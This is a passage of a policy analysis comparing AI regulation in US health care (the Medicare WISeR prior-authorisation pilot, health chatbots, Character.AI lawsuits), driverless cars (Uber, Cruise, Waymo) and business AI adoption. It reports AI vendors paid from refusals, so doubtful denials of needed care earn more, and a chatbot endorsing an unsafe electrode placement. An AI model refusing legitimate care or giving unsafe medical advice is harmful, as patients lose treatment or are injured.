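CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it about six months later. Humata had handled more than 10,000 requests by 1 April, while the first phase of Doctronic's original contract covered 250 patients. In August the FDA, which belongs to the same federal department as CMS, was still asking the public how it should evaluate generative AI.

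AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft doctors' notes, spread faster still. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, about 7,260 doctors used them in more than 2.5 million appointments in roughly the 14 months to the end of 2024, by the group's count. By contrast, the AI retinal tests that followed IDx-DR's authorisation had led to only about 15,000 recorded claims in more than five years. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it for billing also rose quickly, by 25 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to ONC survey figures.

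Device review explains only part of this gap. A scribe needs no camera and no billing code of its own, and the doctor who buys it gets the benefit, though that benefit can be small. Permanente estimated that its scribes saved almost 16,000 hours, which comes to about 22 seconds per appointment. Doctors also check the draft before signing it, so they give up less control to a scribe than to an agent.

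A scribe's mistake can still reach a patient later. If the scribe writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, and the doctor signs the note without noticing, an agent that renews prescriptions may rely on the wrong dose.

### What the vendors are paid for

Medicare normally pays its contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. WISeR's vendors instead receive a percentage of the savings attributed to their work, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates this payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

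Some of the rules discourage careless refusals. A vendor bears the cost of every resubmission, is paid only once per patient however many resubmissions there are, and loses that payment if the patient wins an appeal. But many patients and doctors will give up before appealing. If nobody challenges a refusal, the vendor earns the same fee whether the treatment was useless or badly needed.

CMS also pays vendors less if their quality scores are poor, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to a reporting guide obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. That might do little to deter a vendor from issuing doubtful refusals. Suppose a hypothetical vendor earns $200 for each refusal that stands and makes 1,000 sound refusals, worth $200,000. If it adds 200 doubtful ones and patients overturn 50 of them, the other 150 bring in $30,000. Even if CMS cuts the whole payment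 by 10 percent, the vendor receives $207,000, which is $7,000 more than it would have earned from the sound refusals alone.

CMS can also expel a vendor that is often inaccurate. This is a much bigger threat than a 10 percent cut, but only if someone other than the vendor checks its decisions.

### What the released records show

In March 2026, EFF sued CMS for documents about WISeR. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 additional pages in October. The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March, whose contents Hanson describes.

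| Vendor and state | What CMS raised | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial | None |
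| Innovaccer, Ohio | Portal still not working after a one-month extension | None |

Most of these faults had little to do with the AI's judgment. A vendor's software can reach a decision in five minutes, but that doesn't help a patient whose letter takes three weeks. In Arizona, some doctors received approval but couldn't get paid because Medicare also required a tracking number that often arrived days later, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, compared with CMS's target of 72 hours.

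A later launch would probably have helped, because Innovaccer knew what work remained, including a full test with doctors' offices. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that it hadn't finished testing its software and would have to approve every request automatically until it did. CMS kept the start date. Doctors in Ohio were still complaining in March. One wrote of watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about surgery for spinal fractures.

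The vendors' approval rates are harder to interpret. Washington Post Intelligence figures cited by PYMNTS show that in Texas, where Cohere Health is the vendor, about 62 percent of requests are approved on first submission, rising to 84 percent after physician review. This means that more than half of the requests not approved at first are approved later. Missing paperwork may explain many of these delays, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to submit.

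Private Medicare Advantage plans at least partly approved more than 92 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024. The approval rate under WISeR will probably be lower, because CMS picked services for it that the agency considered prone to waste.

In Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Patients and local coverage rules differ between states, and some refusals may later have become approvals, but a gap this wide calls for a test. CMS could run one at little expense by sending the same few hundred anonymised files to all six vendors and comparing the answers. If one vendor refused half of them and another refused a sixth, differences between patients couldn't explain the gap.

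### Did patients lose care they needed?

CMS presents WISeR as a way to reduce waste. The agency cites estimates that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and that members of private Medicare plans, which use prior authorisation much more, receive 9.2 percent fewer such services. It also notes that after Medicare began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. CMS also cites an evaluation of its earlier prior authorisation programme for routine ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

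That is reasonable evidence for prior authorisation itself, but much weaker evidence for WISeR, which adds AI and pays reviewers out of the savings. CMS calls the evidence on the technology "nascent".

The agency has signed contracts for an evaluation, according to EFF's list of the released records. By June 2026 it had yet to publish comprehensive data, as Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained in a letter. The best measurement so far is from researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota, who used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15 percent fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization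 pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may have been treatment that patients were still waiting for, since use fell most in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, and then partly recovered. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

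Some of the care may also have moved to other states or to hospitals. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that one Oklahoma patient was considering treatment in Kansas, where the rule doesn't apply, and that a New Jersey patient ended up with costlier hospital care. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but researchers could look for one by counting patients by where they live rather than where they were treated, and by including the inpatient care that WISeR leaves out.

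They could also check directly whether patients needed the requested care. Independent doctors could review a random sample of refused and approved requests without knowing the vendor's decision, then follow those patients for a year to see who went to an emergency department, started taking opioids or had the treatment despite a refusal. The sample should include approved requests because unnecessary procedures can injure people.

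WISeR runs until 2031 unless Congress stops it. A planning document from June 2025 listed possible later additions, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Waiting three weeks for a letter would be far more dangerous in those cases than it is for a knee procedure.

### Asking a chatbot instead

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. About seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, and many concerned insurance, including denied claims. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting ChatGPT as useful for health, but even a tenth of the reported 40 million would be far more people than any clinical agent reaches.

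Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether medical advice from language models helps people, in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to name a likely cause and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

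The models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the cases directly. People using the same models named one in less than 35 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45 percent, no better than the people who didn't use them. Participants often left out important details and sometimes missed the right answer among several suggestions.

The models were from 2024, and current ones are much stronger and better at asking follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, which may have made them less careful. But the failure arose in the conversation, so higher scores on medical exams don't guarantee that it has been fixed. A new trial with current models and people who are actually ill would be more informative than another exam.

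ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one of its examples, a chatbot approved placing a surgical electrode where it could have burned the patient. The list ranks experts' concerns and doesn't count injuries.

The evidence on emotional support is somewhat better, at least for software built for the purpose. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, participants with depression who used the therapy chatbot Therabot for four weeks reported an average 51 percent reduction in symptoms. The comparison group was on a waiting list, which is a fair stand-in for people who can't get a therapist. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that most people who confide in general chatbots don't have.

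### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk with invented personas, some of which presented themselves as therapists. The company offered the service as entertainment, so no health regulator examined it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, that February. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots and that the company had released the product to children without adequate safeguards. Other families brought similar suits.

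In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused a death. Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026. It said in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

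Lawsuits were the main check on this product, and they worked slowly. The age limit came 13 months after the first death suit. Liability also protects people less when a company goes bankrupt, because it can't fully compensate those it harmed. Legislators have started to respond. A New Jersey bill that the privacy group EPIC lists among its November 2026 news would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, so an injured user would not have to prove negligence.

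Since August 2025 Illinois has restricted AI therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But its law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The developer of a companion app can avoid such a rule by changing how it describes the app, much as a device maker can avoid device review by calling its product a wellness tool. A rule based on who uses the product, such as a requirement to test any companion app open to children, would be harder to avoid.

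### Would easier approval have kept people off chatbots?

Strict rules for clinical agents pushed people to consumer chatbots only if those people would have used an approved agent had one existed. Chatbot use by people who would otherwise have searched the web or done nothing is new demand, and faster approval would not have changed it.

Most use of chatbots for general medical questions is probably new demand. People get a free, immediate answer about what a test result means or whether a rash looks serious. An approved agent that renews prescriptions or adjusts heart-failure drugs wouldn't answer those questions. A general chatbot can't issue prescriptions, so it is a poor substitute for such an agent when a patient has run out of tablets. Still, if a hypothetical 3 percent of OpenAI's 40 million daily users would have used an approved agent instead, strict rules would have diverted 1.2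 million people a day to chatbots. Nobody has measured the true share.

Displacement is more plausible in mental health. A therapy agent mostly provides conversation, which a general chatbot can imitate closely. The FDA says it has authorised no device that uses generative AI, so an adult who wants AI therapy has only general chatbots, wellness apps and a few trials. An approved product backed by clinicians could plausibly have attracted a fair number of these adults, especially if insurers paid for it. It would have attracted fewer of Character.AI's teenage users, who mostly came to talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer's case is therefore weak evidence for approving clinical agents faster.

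Easier device approval would not have made insurers' tools much rarer, because insurers want to spend less on claims whether or not hospitals have AI agents. In a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, cited by CMS, 92 percent used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. But if Suzanne Levy Friedman is right that companies are waiting for the FDA, device rules have moved engineers and money into administrative tools, even where they haven't changed what patients use. Sixty-six companies applied for six places in WISeR. Some of them might have built clinical products under clearer rules, though many were already processing claims.

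Whether chatbot use does harm overall depends on what it replaces. Suppose people choose the right action 60 percent of the time on their own, 70 percent with a chatbot and 90 percent with a doctor. A user with no access to a doctor gains 10 percentage points, and a user who skips a doctor's visit loses 20. If f is the share who would otherwise have seen a doctor, the chatbot helps on balance when

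10 × (1 − f) > 20 × f, which means f < 1/3

With these numbers, a chatbot could help a rural county with few doctors but harm a city with many. This result depends on how much chatbots improve on what people decide alone. If they add nothing, as in the Oxford trial, every skipped visit is a loss and nobody gains. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although one missed heart attack outweighs many unnecessary appointments.

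Utah could provide much of the missing data. Each group of drugs in the Doctronic pilot moves to phase two separately, so automatic renewals should reach some drugs months before others. If strict rules are pushing patients to chatbots, Utah patients should ask chatbots less often about running out of a drug once the agent can renew it. That decline should be larger than any decline in questions about drugs still in phase one, or in the same questions in Idaho or Nevada. Chatbot companies would have to share counts by state and topic, which they could do without releasing anyone's conversations. The pilot would also have to grow, since a few hundred renewals won't measurably change counts drawn from millions of chats.

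A randomised trial could measure substitution more directly. Researchers could give half the volunteers free access to a supervised clinical agent, record both groups' use of general chatbots with their consent, and compare doctor's visits and missed doses over a year. Volunteers without a regular doctor should form a separate group, because their alternative to the chatbot may be no care.

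## Driverless cars and the move from California to Arizona

Nobody knows how many patients have turned to chatbots because of strict device rules, but the movement of driverless cars between states is easier to track. In December 2016 Uber trucked its self-driving test cars from San Francisco to Arizona, which had almost no rules for them. Fifteen months later one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian there. The details support a weaker conclusion than risk displacement, although the case resembles a textbook example of it.

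### Two sets of rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. One lets a company test with a trained operator behind the wheel, another lets it test with nobody in the car, and a third, the deployment permit, lets it offer the cars to the public. The first dates from 2014 and the other two from April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A commercial passenger service also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

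*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Arizona death, describes the conditions for the first permit. A company had to train its operators and test the car in controlled conditions before taking it onto public roads. The operator had to be driving or actively monitoring the car, and the company couldn't charge passengers. It also had to report crashes and, once a year, its "disengagements", the occasions when the operator or the system switched the automation off. For tests with an empty car, California also required continuous remote monitoring and more extensive testing beforehand.

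Arizona's governor had issued an executive order in 2015 allowing automated cars with or without a person inside. The only condition specific to automation was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. Companies didn't have to apply for permission. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies testing empty cars to send the state a written statement that they met a few basic requirements, but the state had no process for checking it.

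### Uber's move and the death in Tempe

Uber began its San Francisco pilot without a permit. It argued that its cars weren't autonomous under state law because a person had to monitor them constantly (Fortune, 2017). After a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked its fleet to Arizona the next day (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the cars with "open arms and wide open roads" (Auto Rental News, 2016, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

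Uber soon gave in and announced that it would apply for a California permit. It received one for two cars about a week later, eleven weeks after losing the registrations. The DMV also approved 48 backup drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*. Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018) reports that Uber tested about 20 Volvos in the state over the following year. Its base in Tempe, Arizona, was larger, with 40 cars and 254 operators.

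On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Tempe cars was driving itself at 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then switched between labels such as "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

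The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

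The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Uber rarely checked the recordings from the camera that filmed its operators, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

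### Would California's permit have prevented it?

California's rules probably wouldn't have prevented Uber's crash in Arizona. Uber held a California permit on the day of the crash, and San Francisco was one of the four cities where it was testing, according to Governing. California required trained operators, and Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests. Both the state and Uber's own policy required the operator to watch the road. None of the permit conditions that the NTSB lists called for a second operator, regular checks of the camera footage or working emergency brakes. Disengagement reports wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since an operator watching television doesn't take over from the car.

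The permit may have helped indirectly. The DMV could ask an applicant for more information before approving a permit. Uber also ran about half as many cars in California as in Tempe, which meant fewer chances of a crash, but there is no evidence that the permit rules kept the California fleet small.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona go further than California by requiring a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and by having experts review it before any testing. Pennsylvania introduced a similar process, with a voluntary permit, in July 2018. For tests above 25 mph, it asked for either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. A second person in the Tempe car would have made it much harder for the operator to watch a show. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania applied for the permit, and all six had to supply more information before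 they got it.

The Uber case is good evidence that a company will move its tests to avoid a rule, but weak evidence that California's strictness caused the death. California's permit was easy enough to get that Uber had one within three months, and the original dispute was over whether Uber had to apply at all. Arizona's light regulation mattered because no official there had to review Uber's braking design or its one-person crews before the tests began.

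Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's testing a week later. CBS News' *Uber loses self-driving test permit in California* reports that California's DMV told Uber any new permit application would have to address the crash investigations. Uber let its permit expire. The pause led to safety improvements. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian and braked early enough to avoid the crash. When testing resumed that December in Pittsburgh, the cars had two operators, working emergency brakes and a top speed of 25 mph. But Arizona still had no application process in November 2019, so other companies could test there just as Uber had.

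### Cruise lost its permits and Waymo grew

California has many robotaxis despite its strict rules, although it did lose Cruise, which General Motors owned. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise. Within days, its cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

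On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and now uses the technology in a driver-assistance system for private cars, where a human driver is again responsible.

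Pony.ai is closer to an example of regulation pushing a company out of California. The DMV revoked its permit after a car hit a road divider in 2021, later let it test with a safety driver, and then suspended it again. Pony.ai got its permit back but has since moved out of California and now operates in China, according to the California State Assembly. China is a large market, so the permit trouble may not have been the reason for the move.

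Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, stayed in California and grew. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. About 149.5 million of those miles, or 55 percent, were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, compared with 92.1 million in Phoenix. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, when the company was already providing more than a million rides a month in the state.

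Testing is easier to move than a taxi service. Tests produce data and better software, which a company can use anywhere, so Uber lost little by testing in Tempe instead of San Francisco. But a company that wants to sell rides in San Francisco has to run its cars there and follow the local rules.

It is less clear how much those rules slowed Waymo. In January 2019 it held California's only permit for testing without a driver, but by that November it still hadn't started such tests, so the permit requirement wasn't the cause of the delay during those months, at least. The causes of later delays are harder to identify.

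### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers all 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

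The Waymo figures count crashes regardless of fault and come from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same cities. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police.

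Without that last assumption, the human injury rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it rests on few events. The benchmark predicts about 58 such crashes over this distance, and Waymo had three. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Deaths are even rarer. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, so the national average would predict only three or four deaths over Waymo's total mileage.

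The estimated reduction in injuries also depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. If Waymo's adjustment for difficult streets is wrong, these percentages are too, though a modest error wouldn't erase such a large gap between Waymo and human drivers.

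Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Outsiders can also check much of it, because Waymo lists which federal crash reports it counted. According to Quartz, analysts mainly object that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge.

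Two omissions seem more important. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars are there. Crash counts also leave out any harm a car does without hitting something. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

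On the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Keeping them off those streets therefore leads to more injuries, which the case for delay has to include.

### The rules in late 2026

California rewrote its regulations in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country.

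| | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Suspend or revoke the permit | Also limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours |
| Miles with a test driver before a driverless permit | No set number | 50,000 for ordinary cars, 500,000 for heavy vehicles |
| Crash reports to the DMV | Only during testing | Under every permit |
| Other reports | Disengagements during testing | Stuck cars, system failures and total miles; hard braking during testing |
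| Heavy trucks | Banned | Allowed on suitable routes |

Several of these changes correct mistakes in the earlier rules. Companies used to have to send the DMV fewer reports once they had a deployment permit, which is when the most people were exposed to their cars. The DMV learned about stuck robotaxis from news reports and social media. Critics had also warned that counting disengagements could encourage a company to let its software keep driving in doubtful situations, because a more cautious company would report worse numbers.

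California police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says they have had this power since 1 July 2026 and that the company must respond within 72 hours. The notices carry no set penalty. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that the consequences of the record are what matter. Companies must also answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

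Federal oversight of cars already on the road relies heavily on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. In spring 2026 Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which its vehicles drove into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

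The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Its service on ordinary streets continues, at more than half a million rides a week.

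The new penalties made this narrow response possible. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between taking Waymo's permit away and asking for a voluntary change, as it did with Cruise. The failed repair also shows why the DMV should test the next repair independently. It could send the cars through mock work zones on a closed road, with layouts that Waymo hasn't seen.

Waymo responded by also pausing driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Freeway service stopped in all five areas that had it, out of the 13 where Waymo operates (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction therefore led to a pause in states with other rules, rather than moving the risk to them. The cars share a known fault, and a crash in Phoenix after California's finding would have been hard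 to defend. Waymo also does more than half of its driving in California, so it has far more to lose from a dispute with the DMV than Uber had in 2016.

### Why software agents are harder to follow

Regulators can count cars and the miles they drive. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). When Uber left the state, officials knew how many registrations they had revoked and where the cars had gone. If a company moves a prescription agent to servers in another state, officials have no similar record, and the company can run thousands more copies without registering any of them.

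A robotaxi in Phoenix can't pick up someone in San Francisco, but software agents can serve a strict state's residents from outside it. A chatbot run from anywhere can advise a patient in a state that forbids AI prescribing, unless the state can act against the company or against a local pharmacy that fills the prescription. Some of the work behind driverless cars can already be done from elsewhere, since California allows the remote staff who advise stuck cars to work abroad on a foreign driving licence.

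Car crashes are also hard to hide, and companies must report them to NHTSA, although this reporting depends on honesty, as the claims about Cruise's video show. If an agent renews the wrong dose and the patient later has a stroke, people may not connect the two events. To calculate anything like Waymo's injuries per million miles for an agent, a regulator would need a record of every decision, linked to what later happened to the patient.

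## Where AI agents spread first: software, finance and health care compared

AI agents are probably common at software companies and rare in hospitals, as we would expect if strict rules in health care had pushed them into less regulated work. But this might have happened under any rules, since an agent can write and test code entirely on a computer. Banks are a useful check because they took up AI early even though regulators supervise them closely.

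### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. A quarter of US businesses now use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) in Fortune. Comparisons between industries depend on how the bureau words the question.

| Census survey | Information | Finance and insurance | Health care and social assistance | All businesses |
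|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, AI used in producing goods or services | 23.2% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 10% (September) |
| April 2026, AI used in any business function | 39.7% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 19.8% |
| October 2026, AI used in any business function | Over 60% in computing and publishing | – | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The industry figures for 2025 come from TechTarget, and most of the April figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The health-care figures for 2026 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultancy Kent Applied compiled from the bureau's data.

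Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that switching to "any business function" raised the national figure from 10 to 17.3 percent within two months. Health care trailed the national average under the old question and has been slightly ahead of it under the new one. A clinic that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but not to treat patients, would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Whether health care lags therefore depends partly on which uses the survey counts.

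The newest figures are also harder to interpret because in October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the first survey with the new wording, health care's figure fell by 3 points and the national figure fell by 0.4. Sector estimates have standard errors of 1 to 3 points, so health care's drop could be chance, and its present lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that it is ahead.

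The survey also counts a two-person dental practice the same as a hospital chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys and found estimates from 18 to 78 percent, depending on what they counted. An earlier study described in Eastwood's *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* even listed health care among the industries where AI use was concentrated.

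### Using AI and letting it act

These figures measure AI use in general and don't count autonomous agents separately. Both a florist who asks a chatbot to polish an advertisement and a bank whose software freezes accounts on its own count as AI users.

The closest US figure is in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on extra questions the Census Bureau asked last winter. Nationally, 17.9 percent of businesses used AI, and 10.1 percent of those had used it to replace a task that an employee did. Together that gives

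0.179 × 0.101 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of all businesses

This is only a rough guide to how many businesses have agents. An employee may still approve the output of a task that AI took over, and an agent may do work that no employee ever did. The answers are also about a year old, and this technology changes quickly. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84 percent of British businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking. Some of that checking may happen after the AI has acted, so those businesses could have agents too.

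The use of generative AI for coding gives a hint of where agents are likely to be. Among businesses whose staff use generative AI, 34 percent in the information sector and 24 percent in professional and technical services use it for coding and debugging, which is relatively rare overall. The Census Bureau could settle the matter by also asking businesses whether an AI system had taken an action that nobody approved first, such as sending a payment or changing a live website.

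### Why health care lags

Health care's lag is clearer in the number of tasks for which companies use AI. A PYMNTS survey asked about 75 tasks. For 27 of them, at least half of the financial and insurance firms were using AI. In health care, that was true of only 10 tasks.

Health workers are furthest behind other workers in using AI for tasks that device review and licensing, the obvious explanations for slow adoption, don't cover. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a Census survey in which 17.4 percent of health workers used AI for administrative tasks, compared with 29.9 percent of other workers. The gap was wider for generating ideas. A nurse can, for example, ask a chatbot for ideas about a staff rota without FDA approval.

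Nurses may spend less time at a desk, though the gaps remained after the analysis controlled for age, education, income and employment characteristics. Hospital policies and privacy law could also discourage office uses. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, so the survey's exact numbers are not very reliable.

Data is a more direct obstacle. In PYMNTS's *60% of Healthcare Firms Use AI for Chatbots*, health executives' two biggest problems were connecting AI to existing systems and poor or fragmented data, each named by 30 percent. An agent that schedules surgery might need the surgeon's calendar, the operating room's bookings and the insurer's approval, which may be in three separate systems. Certification rules and information-blocking law also influence what those systems share.

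Even with good data, a hospital has to change how people work. If a clerk still prints the agent's schedule and carries it to each department for a signature, the agent saves little time. Economists call these complementary changes, and they can take decades even when no regulator is involved. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first factory use to reach 78 percent of factory power capacity.

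Payment and liability also give health care providers reasons to wait. A clinic paid per visit loses income if an agent makes some visits unnecessary. A hospital may fear that an agent's logs will help a patient sue, much as some hospitals avoided electronic records when courts made them easier to use as evidence.

Differences within health care show that device law can't be the whole explanation. According to Kent Applied's figures, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, although the same device law covers both. Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025) reports that the gap also existed under the old Census question. Nursing homes have extra rules, but they also tend to have less money and fewer technical staff.

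Many businesses across all industries don't see a use for AI. In North Carolina, 63 percent of surveyed businesses with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their business, while 22 percent cited privacy or security, according to the NC Department of Commerce.

### What banks show about regulation

Finance and insurance businesses are more heavily regulated than retailers, but 33.9 percent of them used AI in April 2026, compared with around 14 percent of retailers. The amount of regulation therefore does not determine which sectors adopt AI first, and heavily supervised businesses can be early users.

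But banks and medical device makers face different kinds of rules. Financial regulators generally authorise a firm and then hold it responsible for how it behaves. A bank that wants a new fraud detector needs approval from its own staff, whereas the maker of an agent that adjusts heart drugs may need the FDA to examine the product before it is sold. Evidence from banking therefore can't show that premarket review is harmless. The finance figures also include many small insurance agencies and brokers, which face lighter rules than large banks do.

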